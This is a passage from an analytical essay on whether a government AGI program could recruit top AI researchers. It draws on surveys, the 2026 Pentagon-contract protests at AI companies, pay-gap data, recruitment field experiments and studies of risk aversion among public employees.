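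Aiken and colleagues looked for signs of bias and found little. Their respondents matched the people they had invited in location and company size. When they removed defense and security from the description in the invitation, about as many people replied, which suggests that the subject itself was not what put people off. The few who explained why they had declined said, for instance, that they had no opinion, no time or no idea why they had received the survey. The COVID-19 pandemic had also just begun. None of this rules out a difference in attitudes between those who answered and those who didn't. (CSET's later comparison gives slightly different figures for the survey, 164 responses and a rate of 1.4 percent, which would make the problem worse.)

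RAND's larger sample reduces random error but not this kind of bias, since about 99% of the people it contacted didn't respond. Two Pentagon offices paid for the study, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's federal filing *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*. Engineers who knew this and distrusted the Pentagon might have been less inclined to take part. Zhang and colleagues had the highest response rate, perhaps helped by a lottery that gave one participant in ten a $250 gift card. But their respondents were more likely to be academics than the people who didn't respond, and much of the expertise a state program would need is in industry.

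Comparisons within a survey are more reliable than its totals. Aiken and colleagues assigned the imaginary contracts at random, so at least among respondents, the gap between disaster relief and battlefield contracts can't be due to who chose to respond. The share who felt positive, 38 percent, is a much less reliable estimate of opinion across the whole field.

### From Project Maven to the Anthropic dispute

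In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, and hired Google to work on it. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a protest letter in 2018, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons. Of the AI researchers Zhang and colleagues surveyed a year later, 59 percent supported Google's withdrawal and 9 percent opposed it. Microsoft employees also asked their company in 2018 to drop its bid for a large Pentagon cloud contract, but Microsoft went ahead and won it.

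Google removed the weapons pledge from its public website in February 2025. A year later the Pentagon was asking AI companies to let it use their models for "any lawful purpose." Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let them be used for domestic mass surveillance or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk and told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic went to court. The case was still going in October, when 17 former officials asked an appeals court to reconsider a ruling that they said threatened all defense contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

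Employees of Anthropic's competitors supported it. In late February, 175 people at Google and nearly 50 at OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided," as The Decoder reported, and more than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote separately to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 10 the open letter had nearly 900 signatures and employees of both companies had filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. About half of the open letter's early signers withheld their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*.

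The signers asked their employers to keep refusing the two uses that Anthropic had refused, but not to stop working with the military altogether. One of those uses, killing without human oversight, had also made most of RAND's respondents uncomfortable. Some signers might be willing to work for a state program that accepted those limits and could prove it was keeping them.

The letters didn't stop the contracts. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Google followed in April. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal when word of it leaked, and about 1,000 had by early May. Managers told staff that Google "proudly"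 works with the military. On May 1 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks (*Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, EconoTimes, 2026).

Fewer people left their jobs. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior hardware and robotics employee at OpenAI, resigned in March, saying that lethal autonomy and surveillance without judicial oversight had deserved more deliberation. She was not a researcher and did not lead robotics engineering, according to a correction in The Decoder (2026), so her departure is weak evidence about the people a state AGI program would most want. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director left in June over the Pentagon contracts.

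Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, was closer to the safety idealist. According to Kanchwala's *I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience*, he spent months arguing inside the company for stronger limits on military use and resigned after it signed without them. In October, Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had joined to work on electricity grids, also resigned. Her objection went further than the open letter's. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, she told Biddle (2026) that she could no longer work for a company that was going to help kill people. Biddle contrasts her with the many researchers who have quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several other DeepMind staff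 who had resigned or were leaving over military work.

On November 12 two unions asked a British government body to trigger a union ballot at DeepMind, where staff objected to the military contracts. About 1,000 people would qualify for membership, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Much of this protest came from London, where DeepMind has its headquarters. An American program that required citizenship could not have hired Liguori, an Italian living in London. Dissent at DeepMind may therefore be better evidence of opinion in the field as a whole than of opinion among the people Washington could recruit.

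Movement toward defense work attracts less attention, because people who take jobs with contractors seldom publish letters about it. Counting news stories would therefore be a misleading way to compare how many people seek out military work with how many leave over it. A few senior people have taken on military roles publicly. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time reserve officers, including OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, and its former research chief, Bob McGrew.

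### Why intentions and choices differ

In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 31 percent of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Known departures from Google's AI staff in 2026 were far below that share. Part of the gap comes from the survey question, which grouped threats with resignations and described a more extreme project. Google had agreed to supply general-purpose models under a contract stating that they should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts said the clause didn't bind the Pentagon, but it gave uneasy employees a reason to stay.

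People say they would resign more often than they do, probably mainly because resigning means losing a salary and answering a survey doesn't. Only a few of the CSET respondents, who could choose from a list of possible reactions to a contract, said they would resign, threaten to resign or protest in public. The most common form of opposition was to avoid working on the project, which people at a large company can do with very little consequence.

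Even signing a protest letter may have become riskier for employees. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power, and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists where people used to organize. The Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported that DeepMind staff feared harming their careers if they spoke up. Google's leaders could also point out that most of their competitors had accepted similar terms, which was not true in 2018.

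The number of signatures doesn't measure how many people objected. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has nearly 200,000 employees, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), so 1,000 signatures equal about half of one percent of its workforce. But most of those employees don't build AI, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues had never heard of the letter. Some who agreed with it presumably kept quiet.

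Stated intentions can exaggerate support as well as opposition. The 64 percent who were willing to work on a hypothetical contract would have kept their employer, salary and colleagues. A state program would ask them to give up at least some of these, so under the acceptance rule described earlier, many would have a much higher threshold for joining. The surveys can indicate which researchers would lean toward a government program, but they are a poor basis for predicting how many would sign up.

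### From contract work to a government job

People who work for a government contractor can overlook who the customer is, which they could hardly do if the government employed them directly. Only 17 percent of the CSET respondents said they always knew who funded their projects. Just over half said they had ever worked for an employer with Pentagon contracts, yet federal records showed that 63 percent were working for one at the time. Plenty of people who would never apply to the Pentagon already help supply it without giving it much thought.

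An employee who dislikes a contract can also move to another project, as many respondents said they would. A program with a single goal might have no other project to move to. Mild objectors, who stay at companies, would then have to do the work or leave, so they would be more likely to resign or never apply.

Working for a company also gives researchers some protection from the state's demands, because the company can turn down a contract, as Google did after Maven and Anthropic did in 2026, and its staff can press it to do so. More than 75 percent of the CSET respondents trusted their own employer to develop AI in the public interest, while only a minority trusted the US government or military. For many of them, joining a state program would mean leaving an employer they trusted to work for a government they didn't. Trust in employers may have fallen since the survey, especially at Google,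 and that would narrow the gap without making the government more attractive.

Government employment could appeal to some critics because someone with a clearance and a post inside the program might be able to see how the military uses AI systems. One of the DeepMind researcher's complaints was that staff could not see or verify how the military would use the systems they built. In its own negotiations, OpenAI proposed having cleared researchers track how the government used its models and advise on the risks, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), though Pentagon officials seemed likely to resist so much company influence. A safety idealist might prefer a government job to a company one if it came with real access to information about military use.

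If the government took over a company or directed its teams, the distinction between contract work and state employment would partly disappear, and the resignations of 2026 would matter more. The former Google employee who had left over Maven said that people working on general-purpose AI had never expected to find themselves at a defense contractor. *The Race for U.S. Technical Talent* (Gehlhaus, Ryseff and Corrigan, 2023) describes technical workers as highly mobile, so many could leave. The people who object most strongly have already begun to go. Probably too few have left to change the overall makeup of a company as large as Google, but safety teams are small, and losing one person like Turner could make a difference to them. The government would also find it awkward to recruit from Anthropic, because it tried to drive away the company's customers after Anthropic insisted on limits that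 many of its researchers presumably support.

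## Whether the government would be left with weaker candidates

Researchers who had no objection to working for the state might still turn it down over money, especially those with the best offers elsewhere. Economists call this adverse selection. When an employer offers everyone roughly the same pay, the people who could earn more elsewhere decline, and those who accept are weaker on average than the full group it approached.

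Suppose five researchers have outside offers of $200,000, $300,000, $500,000, $900,000 and $2 million, and each offer reflects the researcher's ability. A program that pays everyone $400,000 gets only the two weakest. If it pays the average of the five offers, $780,000, it gets the third but not the best two. If it then cuts pay to the average of what its three recruits could earn elsewhere, about $333,000, it loses the best of them, and it could go on cutting until only the weakest is left. Governments set salaries by schedule, so a state program probably wouldn't keep cutting pay this way, but it could easily fail to hire the best two.

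The argument assumes that companies pay the most to the people who would be best at the program's own work, and that those people don't care enough about the mission to join anyway.

### How large the pay gap is

Federal pay is fairly flat, as the argument assumes. The Congressional Budget Office's *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees in 2022* (2024) compared federal civilians with private employees of similar education, occupation and experience. Federal employees with a doctorate or professional degree earned $62.30 an hour, 29 percent less than the $87.40 earned by their private counterparts. Benefits cost employers about the same in both sectors, so the gap in total compensation was smaller, at 22 percent. The wage gap had grown since 2011–2015, mainly because lawmakers gave federal employees smaller raises than private workers received.

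Federal pay falls furthest behind private pay for the highest earners. Among people whose highest degree was a bachelor's, the median federal employee earned more than the median private employee, but the average federal wage was 10 percent lower because the best-paid private employees earned so much more than their federal counterparts. Federal pay is therefore attractive to a typical graduate but not to an exceptional one. In 2022 the highest salary on the federal schedule for top officials was $226,300.

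Adverse selection may explain part of the 29 percent gap. The most able people with doctorates may already have gone to companies, and the Congressional Budget Office couldn't measure natural ability or motivation. The comparison also includes lawyers and doctors, so it is only a rough guide to what scientists give up.

The best figures on AI researchers compare companies with universities, not with the government. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to Census Bureau data on the jobs and earnings of 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. In 2015 dollars, pay for the top 1 percent rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in academia. The gap grew about fivefold, to $1.5 million a year.

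That probably understates the gap today, because the earnings data leave out unexercised stock options and end before ChatGPT was released. Meta has since reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*).

Roy's warning about comparing groups also applies to the $1.5 million, which doesn't measure what even a leading academic would gain by leaving. Akcigit and colleagues have a better estimate for ordinary movers, finding that academics who went to industry ended up earning 63 percent more than similar academics who moved between universities. The pay gap is large for most researchers and much larger for a few, so a state program that paid like a university might hire plenty of competent people but hardly any of the stars.

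Despite the pay gap, only about 3.4 percent of academic AI researchers a year were leaving for industry by the early 2020s, though the rate among those under 40 was 6.6 percent in 2021. Some who stayed had no offer, but many presumably valued the freedom that universities give them. A secret program could not offer that freedom, so researchers might be more likely to leave it than a university that paid the same salary.

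The academics who leave for industry seem to be disproportionately the strong ones. Schneier and Sanders cite a model based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The two groups differ in both career stage and citations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to ability. But it suggests that an employer with university-level pay would have the most trouble competing for young researchers who were already well known.

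### Whether the best-paid are the best

Outside offers are an imperfect measure of ability. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm in the next one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. If the two groups were about equally able, companies were partly rewarding luck and visibility. A government might then be able to hire some of the people companies had overlooked, but it would need good researchers to judge their work.

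Companies also pay for what is useful to them. An engineer who can make a chatbot cheaper to run may be worth more to a company than one who is exceptionally good at finding dangerous behavior in models, while a cautious state program might value the second engineer more. If so, adverse selection would be milder for safety and security work than for model training. This is an inference from how markets work, and companies' demand for security staff could weaken it.

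Schneier and Sanders doubt that star researchers are worth what they cost. They argue that the most consequential science comes from teams and strong institutions, and they want universities to spread pay more evenly and compete for talent on their mission. But stars can make a team better, and a program short of time might not be able to wait for a strong institution to develop. A program could probably do without most of the industry's highest earners, but it would be in trouble without anyone who had trained a frontier model.

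### Who comes despite a good offer

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) challenges the other assumption, that well-paid people won't come for the mission. It models a person with ability a and prosociality s, meaning how much she values helping others. She applies if she expects to get more from the job, including the satisfaction of helping, than V(a), what she could get elsewhere. V rises faster with ability than the job's rewards do, so people above some level of ability don't apply. That level is higher for people who care more about helping others. Even if ability and prosociality are unrelated in the population, they are positively correlated among the most able applicants, because only someone who cared a great deal would pass up such good alternatives.

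Higher pay can increase the share of outstanding researchers in a program while lowering the average value its staff place on the mission. In an invented example, 100 ordinary researchers would each lose 3 units by joining and 100 outstanding ones would each lose 12. In both groups, the value people place on the mission is spread evenly from 0 to 16 units, and people join if that value exceeds their loss. About 81 of the ordinary researchers join, with an average mission value of 9.5, and 25 of the outstanding ones join, with an average of 14. If the program raises pay by 3 units, all 100 ordinary researchers and 44 outstanding ones join. The outstanding share of the staff rises from 24 to 30 percent and average mission value falls from 10.6 to 9.4, though the outstanding recruits still average 12.5.

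Low pay would therefore leave a program with few outstanding researchers, and those few might be the most single-minded people on the staff, whether about beating China or preventing a disaster.

### Three experiments on pay and motivation

A government willing to spend heavily on AGI could afford to match the companies' pay. Paying 300 researchers $2 million each would cost $600 million a year, less than 1 percent of the roughly $100 billion cost of a program on the scale of Apollo. Pay rules and politics would be bigger obstacles than the budget. Some people would also object that such salaries would attract greedy people and put off dedicated ones. Economists have tested this idea in field experiments in Mexico, Zambia and Uganda.

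In 2011, the Mexican government was hiring 350 community development agents to improve public services in poor and often violent areas. In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) randomly varied the wage advertised at 106 recruitment sites, with 65 advertising 5,000 pesos a month and 41 advertising 3,750. The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam that measured intelligence, personality and interest in public service.

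The higher wage attracted better applicants. *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, reports that they scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the IQ test, had earned 22 percent more in their previous jobs, and scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on motivation for public service. There was therefore no sign that higher pay had deterred people who wanted to serve the public.

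The government then chose at random which eligible applicants would get an offer. The higher wage raised the acceptance rate from 43 percent to 58 percent. At the lower wage, people were much less willing to accept jobs that were far away or in the least developed municipalities, but at the higher wage these drawbacks made almost no difference. Better pay might also help a state AGI program fill posts at a remote guarded site. However, the experiment collected no data on recruits after they started work, so it can't show whether those hired at the higher wage did the job any better.

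The experiment in Zambia did measure performance. In 2010 the government was creating a new civil service post for rural health workers and wanted to hire two for each of 167 communities. In half of the 48 districts, chosen at random, recruitment posters advertised a chance to "boost your career" and rise to jobs such as nurse or clinical officer. In the other half, the posters read, "Want to serve your community?" All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so any later difference in performance should come from the kind of people each poster attracted.

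Ashraf and colleagues found that the career poster drew applicants who were, on average, more talented but less prosocial. The most talented applicants, however, were equally prosocial under either poster, as the model predicts, and the selection panels hired mostly from this group. Recruits who answered the career poster made 29 percent more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the communities they served, the share of children under five who were underweight fell by 25 percent.

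Evidence from Uganda points the other way. BRAC, a large nonprofit, was recruiting women from its microfinance groups as part-time health promoters, who visit households to give health advice and sell medicines and household goods. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, varied the earnings advertised in the recruitment leaflet. Some women read that they could earn up to 200,000 Ugandan shillings a month, others that they could earn up to 30,000, and others that they would earn at least 7,000.

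Advertising higher earnings attracted 36 percent more applicants, but women who had already volunteered in health were less likely to apply. In a parallel experiment on how women saw the job, about 40 percent of the comparison group thought it put private gain ahead of community health, and the high-pay leaflet raised that figure by 7 percentage points, according to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*. Recruits from the high-pay group did worse at the job, and after two years were 14 percentage points more likely to have quit than those from the low-pay group.

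| | Mexico | Zambia | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Community development agent | Rural health worker | Part-time health promoter |
| What recruiters varied | Monthly wage | Emphasis on career or community | Advertised earnings |
| Effect of better rewards on applicants | More able, at least as motivated | More able, less prosocial on average | More numerous, fewer with volunteer experience |
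| Effect on work after hiring | Not measured | Better | Worse, with more quitting |

### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that the women in Uganda knew less about the job and so inferred more about it from the pay. The job combined health care with sales, and high pay made it look more like sales. In Mexico the work was clearly public service, whatever it paid. The Zambian job was also new, but the poster that stressed careers made clear that the job was in the national health system and described a path to nursing and medicine.

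The employers also chose among applicants differently. Zambian panels picked the most talented people from the pool, which is why the decline in average prosociality did no harm. A BRAC officer had only two or three candidates for each vacancy, so could be much less selective. In the model by Ashraf and colleagues, an employer who picked at random could face a trade-off between talent and prosociality, while one who hired only the most talented would not.

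Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what the experiments varied and measured. A promise of promotion may attract different people than a promise of cash. The Mexican experiment measured motivation with a questionnaire, and applicants hoping for a job could exaggerate their answers more easily than the past volunteering that counted in Uganda. Deserranno attributes the extra quitting in Uganda to the loss of socially motivated recruits, but it might also reflect disappointment. Ashraf and colleagues, citing the same study, link it to recruits earning less than the leaflet had led them to expect.

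As in the Ugandan case, candidates for a secret program could not see the job and would look for clues about it. A salary of $2 million might make a safety idealist think the program was meant to win at any cost, and a patriot think that working there was more like joining another tech company than serving the country. The government could reduce this risk by explaining publicly what the money was for, or by letting serious candidates see enough of the work that they relied less on the salary to judge it.

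None of the experiments tested pay offers as far apart as the ones AI researchers would be choosing between. In Mexico, the higher wage was a third above the lower one, and applicants' average wage in their last jobs, 4,276 pesos, was between the two. A comparable offer to the top 1 percent of AI researchers would be around $2 million. In Zambia, just over half of the people qualified to apply were out of work or in unpaid jobs. These findings apply more directly to a junior engineer choosing between a government salary and a decent company salary than to someone several labs are trying to hire.

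The experiments also treated motivation as a single scale on which more was better. A higher salary at a state AGI program could replace safety idealists with hawks, or the reverse, without changing the average level of commitment. Tests of civic duty and records of volunteering might not reveal the change.

### Tech Force and War Force

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched Tech Force in December 2025 to bring early-career technology workers into federal agencies for two years. It aimed to recruit 1,000 people in the first cohort. By mid-November 2026 about 500 were at work, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

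The shortfall shows only how many people joined, so it doesn't prove that good engineers don't want government jobs. The government could have filled all 1,000 places with people no company wanted, or it could have ended up with 500 because it turned away everyone who wasn't excellent. An agency can also try to fix a shortfall by hiring weaker candidates.

The timing suggests that slow hiring caused much of the shortfall. In May the program had hired roughly 200 people, but only 10 had started work, and a month later about 60 had. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said that onboarding took a long time. Another official, Pete Waterman, wrote that the federal hiring preference for veterans had made it hard for the program to recruit. OPM says that agencies are "hungry for this talent" and that it will reach its goal.

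Delay can still lower the quality of recruits, because a candidate with a good offer from a company may not be able to keep it open for months. Security vetting could make the wait even longer at a state AGI program. To find out whether delay has lowered the quality of Tech Force's recruits, an analyst would have to know who dropped out and what jobs they took instead. Comparing the recruits with engineers whom companies hired at the same stage of their careers would also help.

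Even if the recruits turned out to be excellent, that would be weak evidence that the government could recruit elite researchers. People early in their careers usually have less pay to give up, and a two-year term limits the loss. Tech Force has also brought in more people than the few hundred Aschenbrenner expects on the core team of a state AGI program. That program would need fewer people, but they would be much harder to recruit.

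On June 30, Graham (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent* that the Pentagon has its own branch of Tech Force, called War Force. NASA Force started in March, and Kupor plans more tracks for particular departments. Separate tracks let candidates choose by mission as well as by pay. An engineer who wants to work on spacecraft but not on weapons can apply to NASA Force, so the people who choose War Force may be more comfortable with military work than Tech Force recruits in general.

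The total of about 500 covers engineers in various agencies (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*), so it can't show whether the Pentagon has had more trouble recruiting than the others. Separate figures on applications and acceptances would help. If pay and terms were similar, a difference between War Force and NASA Force would show fairly directly how much an agency's purpose affects who wants to work there.

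### Government bodies that have hired from the labs

Some government bodies have hired people the leading labs would have liked to keep. Britain founded its AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked on governance at OpenAI. The institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is generous for the British civil service but far below what a top researcher can earn at an AI company. In 2024, its American counterpart hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback.

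These appointments disprove the strongest version of the adverse-selection argument, which is that government pay makes it impossible to hire anyone with an excellent outside option. They also fit the model by Ashraf and colleagues, in which the able people who accept lower pay are those who care most about the work. A well-known researcher may also attract others who want to work with them, which would add to the value of the first such hire.

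But we can't tell from a few prominent recruits how many others declined, and the British institute differs from a state AGI program in ways that would affect who joined. It tests models that companies have built, and it publishes much of its research. Its purpose appeals to safety idealists, including people who believe nobody should be racing to build AGI. A state laboratory trying to build AGI first could offer the same salaries and still fail to attract them. At government pay, it could probably hire them most easily for a safety or testing unit with real independence. The teams that trained the models might need salaries much closer to the companies'.

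## Whether people who choose government work avoid risk

A government job at this level usually pays less than a company job but is harder to lose. If people join mainly for that security, a state AGI program might end up with cautious staff, who might then be cautious about AGI too. Most studies find that public employees are a little more careful than others with their own money and careers. But there is little evidence that people who avoid risks to themselves also avoid imposing them on others.

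### How to measure personal risk aversion

Economists call someone risk averse if she prefers a sure sum to a gamble that is worth more on average. For example, she might take £45 for certain over a 50 percent chance of £100. *Risk aversion and public sector employment* (Chang 2023) uses a standard formula from investment theory, U = E − Aσ², where U is the value an investor places on an investment, E is its average return, σ² is the variance of that return (a measure of how much it varies) and A is her risk aversion. Suppose shares return 4 percentage points more than a savings account on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. By this formula, an investor with an A of 1 should put half her money in shares, and one with an A of 2 should put in a quarter.

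The easiest way to estimate risk aversion is to ask people about it. The German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same people year after year, has them rate their own willingness to take risks. But people may describe themselves as they think a civil servant or an entrepreneur ought to be, and Chang cites experiments in which what people said about risk didn't match what they did. Researchers can instead offer a choice between a lottery and a sure reward, though usually for small sums. They can also look at what households own, where the stakes are larger, but savings depend on house prices, debts and help from parents as well as on attitudes to risk.

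### What public employees do with their own money

In 2000 a Dutch survey offered everyone who completed it a reward worth 25 guilders, or about €11. People could take a gift certificate or a national lottery ticket, or give the money to charity. *Public Sector Employees* (Buurman, Delfgaauw and colleagues, 2012) compared the choices of 2,662 employees and found that 48 percent of private-sector employees took the lottery ticket, compared with 35 percent of public-sector employees. Part of the gap came from differences in who worked in each sector. Women, for instance, chose the ticket less often than men and were much more common in the public sector. Adjusting for sex, age, income, education and other characteristics reduced the gap to 6.6 percentage points.

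State lotteries generally pay out less than they take in, so even someone with no special dislike of risk might prefer the certificate. The choice also measures only a person's willingness to take *extra* risk. Buurman and colleagues point out that private employees may already face more risk at work and so be less willing to add more. If so, the survey would understate the difference in risk aversion between the sectors.

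Public employees with long service chose the lottery about as often as newcomers, which suggests that they were already cautious when they arrived. But the survey questioned each person only once, so it can't properly separate selection from socialization. For example, bolder recruits from earlier years might have left.

Public employees' caution seemed to last longer than their generosity. New public employees were more likely than their private counterparts to give the reward to charity, but the difference disappeared after several years and later reversed. Public employees who felt underpaid were especially unlikely to donate, perhaps because they thought they were already giving enough at work. People who take a large pay cut to join a government AGI program might eventually feel the same way.

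Chang followed 6,276 South Korean employees from 2000 to 2017 and measured how much of their wealth was in real estate, which had much steadier returns over the period than stocks or bonds. People who began their careers in the public sector started with about 68 percent of their wealth in real estate, compared with about 63 percent for those who began in the private sector. The gap stayed about the same over their careers. These results separate selection from socialization better than the Dutch survey does, and they support selection, although Chang had to use what people owned when they started work to infer their attitudes before they were hired.

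Real estate is an odd measure of caution, however. Chang counts bank deposits as financial assets, so someone with all her savings in the bank would look bolder than someone who had borrowed heavily to buy an apartment. In about 30 percent of the observations, people owned no real estate, probably more because of house prices than because of their taste for risk. A separate, more convincing check found that public employees were also less likely to hold stocks.

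A German study, *Where Does the Good Shepherd Go?* (Ayaita, 2019), used data on 13,683 people to study civic virtue, the motive to contribute to society. People with more civic virtue were more likely to work in the public sector, even after the study controlled for altruism, risk aversion, laziness and a weak interest in money. An earlier version by Ayaita, Gülal and Yang found evidence that civic-minded people choose public jobs, but no evidence that the jobs make people more civic-minded. Government work could therefore attract both civic-minded people and people who want security, for different reasons.

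The other study, *Individual Risk Aversion and Public Sector Socialization* (Lee, Wang and Tai, January 2026), tested whether public employment makes people more cautious, using the German panel from 2008 to 2018 to follow individuals over time. Lee, Wang and Tai found that time in the public sector had no separate effect once they accounted for total work experience. They saw signs of a small rise in risk aversion among long-serving public employees, but further comparisons of the same people over time suggested that their risk aversion was stable. The study tested only the effect of public employment, so it can't show whether cautious people were more likely to choose public jobs in the first place.

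### When the risk falls on other people

Chang also cites an experiment that found no special caution in the public sector. In it, 150 public and 150 private managers in the United States answered a well-known question about which of two programs to use against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 24 percent of the public managers and 28 percent of the private ones chose the gamble. When the same outcomes were described as deaths, 77 percent of the public managers and 64 percent of the private ones did.

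Each of these groups had only about 75 people, so the 13-point gap could be chance. Concluding that the public managers were no more cautious than the private managers is safer than concluding that they were bolder. They were also no more attached to existing arrangements in two other problems, about hiring a contractor and buying software. The experiment tested people at only one point in their careers, so it can't separate selection from socialization either.

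The experiment's results may differ from those of the Dutch and Korean studies because it measured something else. Those studies measured what people did with their own money, whereas the managers in the experiment made hypothetical decisions about strangers' lives and their employers' budgets. Public employees could easily be cautious with their own money and still take as much risk as anyone else when the consequences fall on other people.

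The wording of the disease problem mattered far more than the sector people worked in. *Decision biases and heuristics among emergency managers* reports similar results from a national survey of American county officials, who were sensitive to wording even when deciding matters within their own expertise. In a race to build AGI, a team that thinks of a pause as losing its lead over China might take a gamble that it would refuse if it thought of the pause as keeping most of that lead.

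### Why the two kinds of risk can come apart

Personal risk aversion might have no effect at all on a decision that endangers other people. To see why, we can add a term to the investment formula for a government engineer who must decide whether to approve a dangerous test:

U = E − Aσ² + wB.

E and σ² describe her income, B is the net benefit she expects the test to bring to other people, and w is how much she cares about them. If her salary and career will be the same whether the test goes well or badly, then E and σ² don't depend on what she decides, so her risk aversion, A, doesn't affect her choice. Two engineers with different levels of risk aversion would make the same decision if they cared equally about others and expected the same consequences.

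Someone who took the job for its pension might therefore approve the test. A researcher who risked her own future by giving up a fortune in company stock to beat China might approve it too. But another researcher who gave up just as much to prevent a disaster might refuse. The sacrifice shows how much these two researchers care about their missions, but not how much danger to others they would accept.

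In practice, the decision would often affect the engineer's career, and her caution could then push her either way. She might insist on more tests if her managers punished accidents, but approve the test to protect her job if they punished delay. Chang cites a study in which employees who identified with their organization were more willing to blow the whistle, but this link was weaker among the more risk-averse. A program full of people who feared for their careers could be more dangerous than one that had a few people without that fear.

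The worst AI disasters would harm the staff too, so an engineer who feared for her own life would have a selfish reason to be careful. But the studies of public employees mostly measured attitudes to money and careers, and fear of losing a job is different from fear of dying. People also disagree about how likely such a disaster is, so even the most anxious person on the staff might see nothing to worry about in an AI test.

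### Whether personal caution carries over

There is little evidence on whether people's attitudes to personal risk predict the decisions they make for others, partly because most researchers have instead studied whether people on average take more risk for others than for themselves. To predict how a program's staff would behave, we would need to know whether the people who take the most risk for themselves also take the most for others. The two questions can have different answers, because if everyone took slightly more risk with other people's money, the average would rise, but the same people could still be the boldest.

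Reviews disagree slightly about whether people, on average, take more or less risk for others than for themselves. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference. People took more risk for themselves than for others in medical decisions, and less in decisions about relationships. *Risk-taking on behalf of others* (Eriksen, Kvaløy and Luzuriaga, 2020) describes a review of 128 papers that found slightly more risk-taking for others. In *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, Mayiwar tested 1,337 professionals, including leaders in local government and a hospital, and found no consistent difference.

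A few experiments test more directly whether people who take risks for themselves also take them for others. In *Risk preference and choice stochasticity during decisions for other people* (Rigoli, Preller and Dolan, 2018), 40 people each made 600 choices between a sure sum and a 50–50 chance of double or nothing, half for themselves and half for the next participant. Those who gambled most for themselves also tended to gamble most for the other person, with a correlation of 0.59. Participants' risk-taking for themselves accounted for about a third of the variation in how they ranked when choosing for someone else. The link is substantial, but the group was small and played for only a few pounds.

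In a similar experiment, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2017), in *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making*, analyzed the choices of 99 people. The participants' risk aversion averaged 0.60 when they chose for themselves, 0.55 for a friend and 0.36 for a stranger, where zero means indifference to risk and higher numbers mean more aversion. The ten who liked risk seemed to become more careful when they chose for others, though ten people are too few to be sure. Both cautious and bold people may feel less strongly about risks that strangers bear. If so, their own attitudes to risk would still affect what they choose for others, but less than when they choose for themselves.

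People are also inconsistent from one task to the next in whether they take more or less risk for others than for themselves. Eriksen and colleagues had 190 people do three tasks, once for themselves and once for someone else: a gamble, a choice between jobs, and an investment. Only 3 percent took more risk for the other person in all three tasks or less risk in all three. A recruiter who watched a candidate handle someone else's money in one test would learn little about how she would handle it in another.

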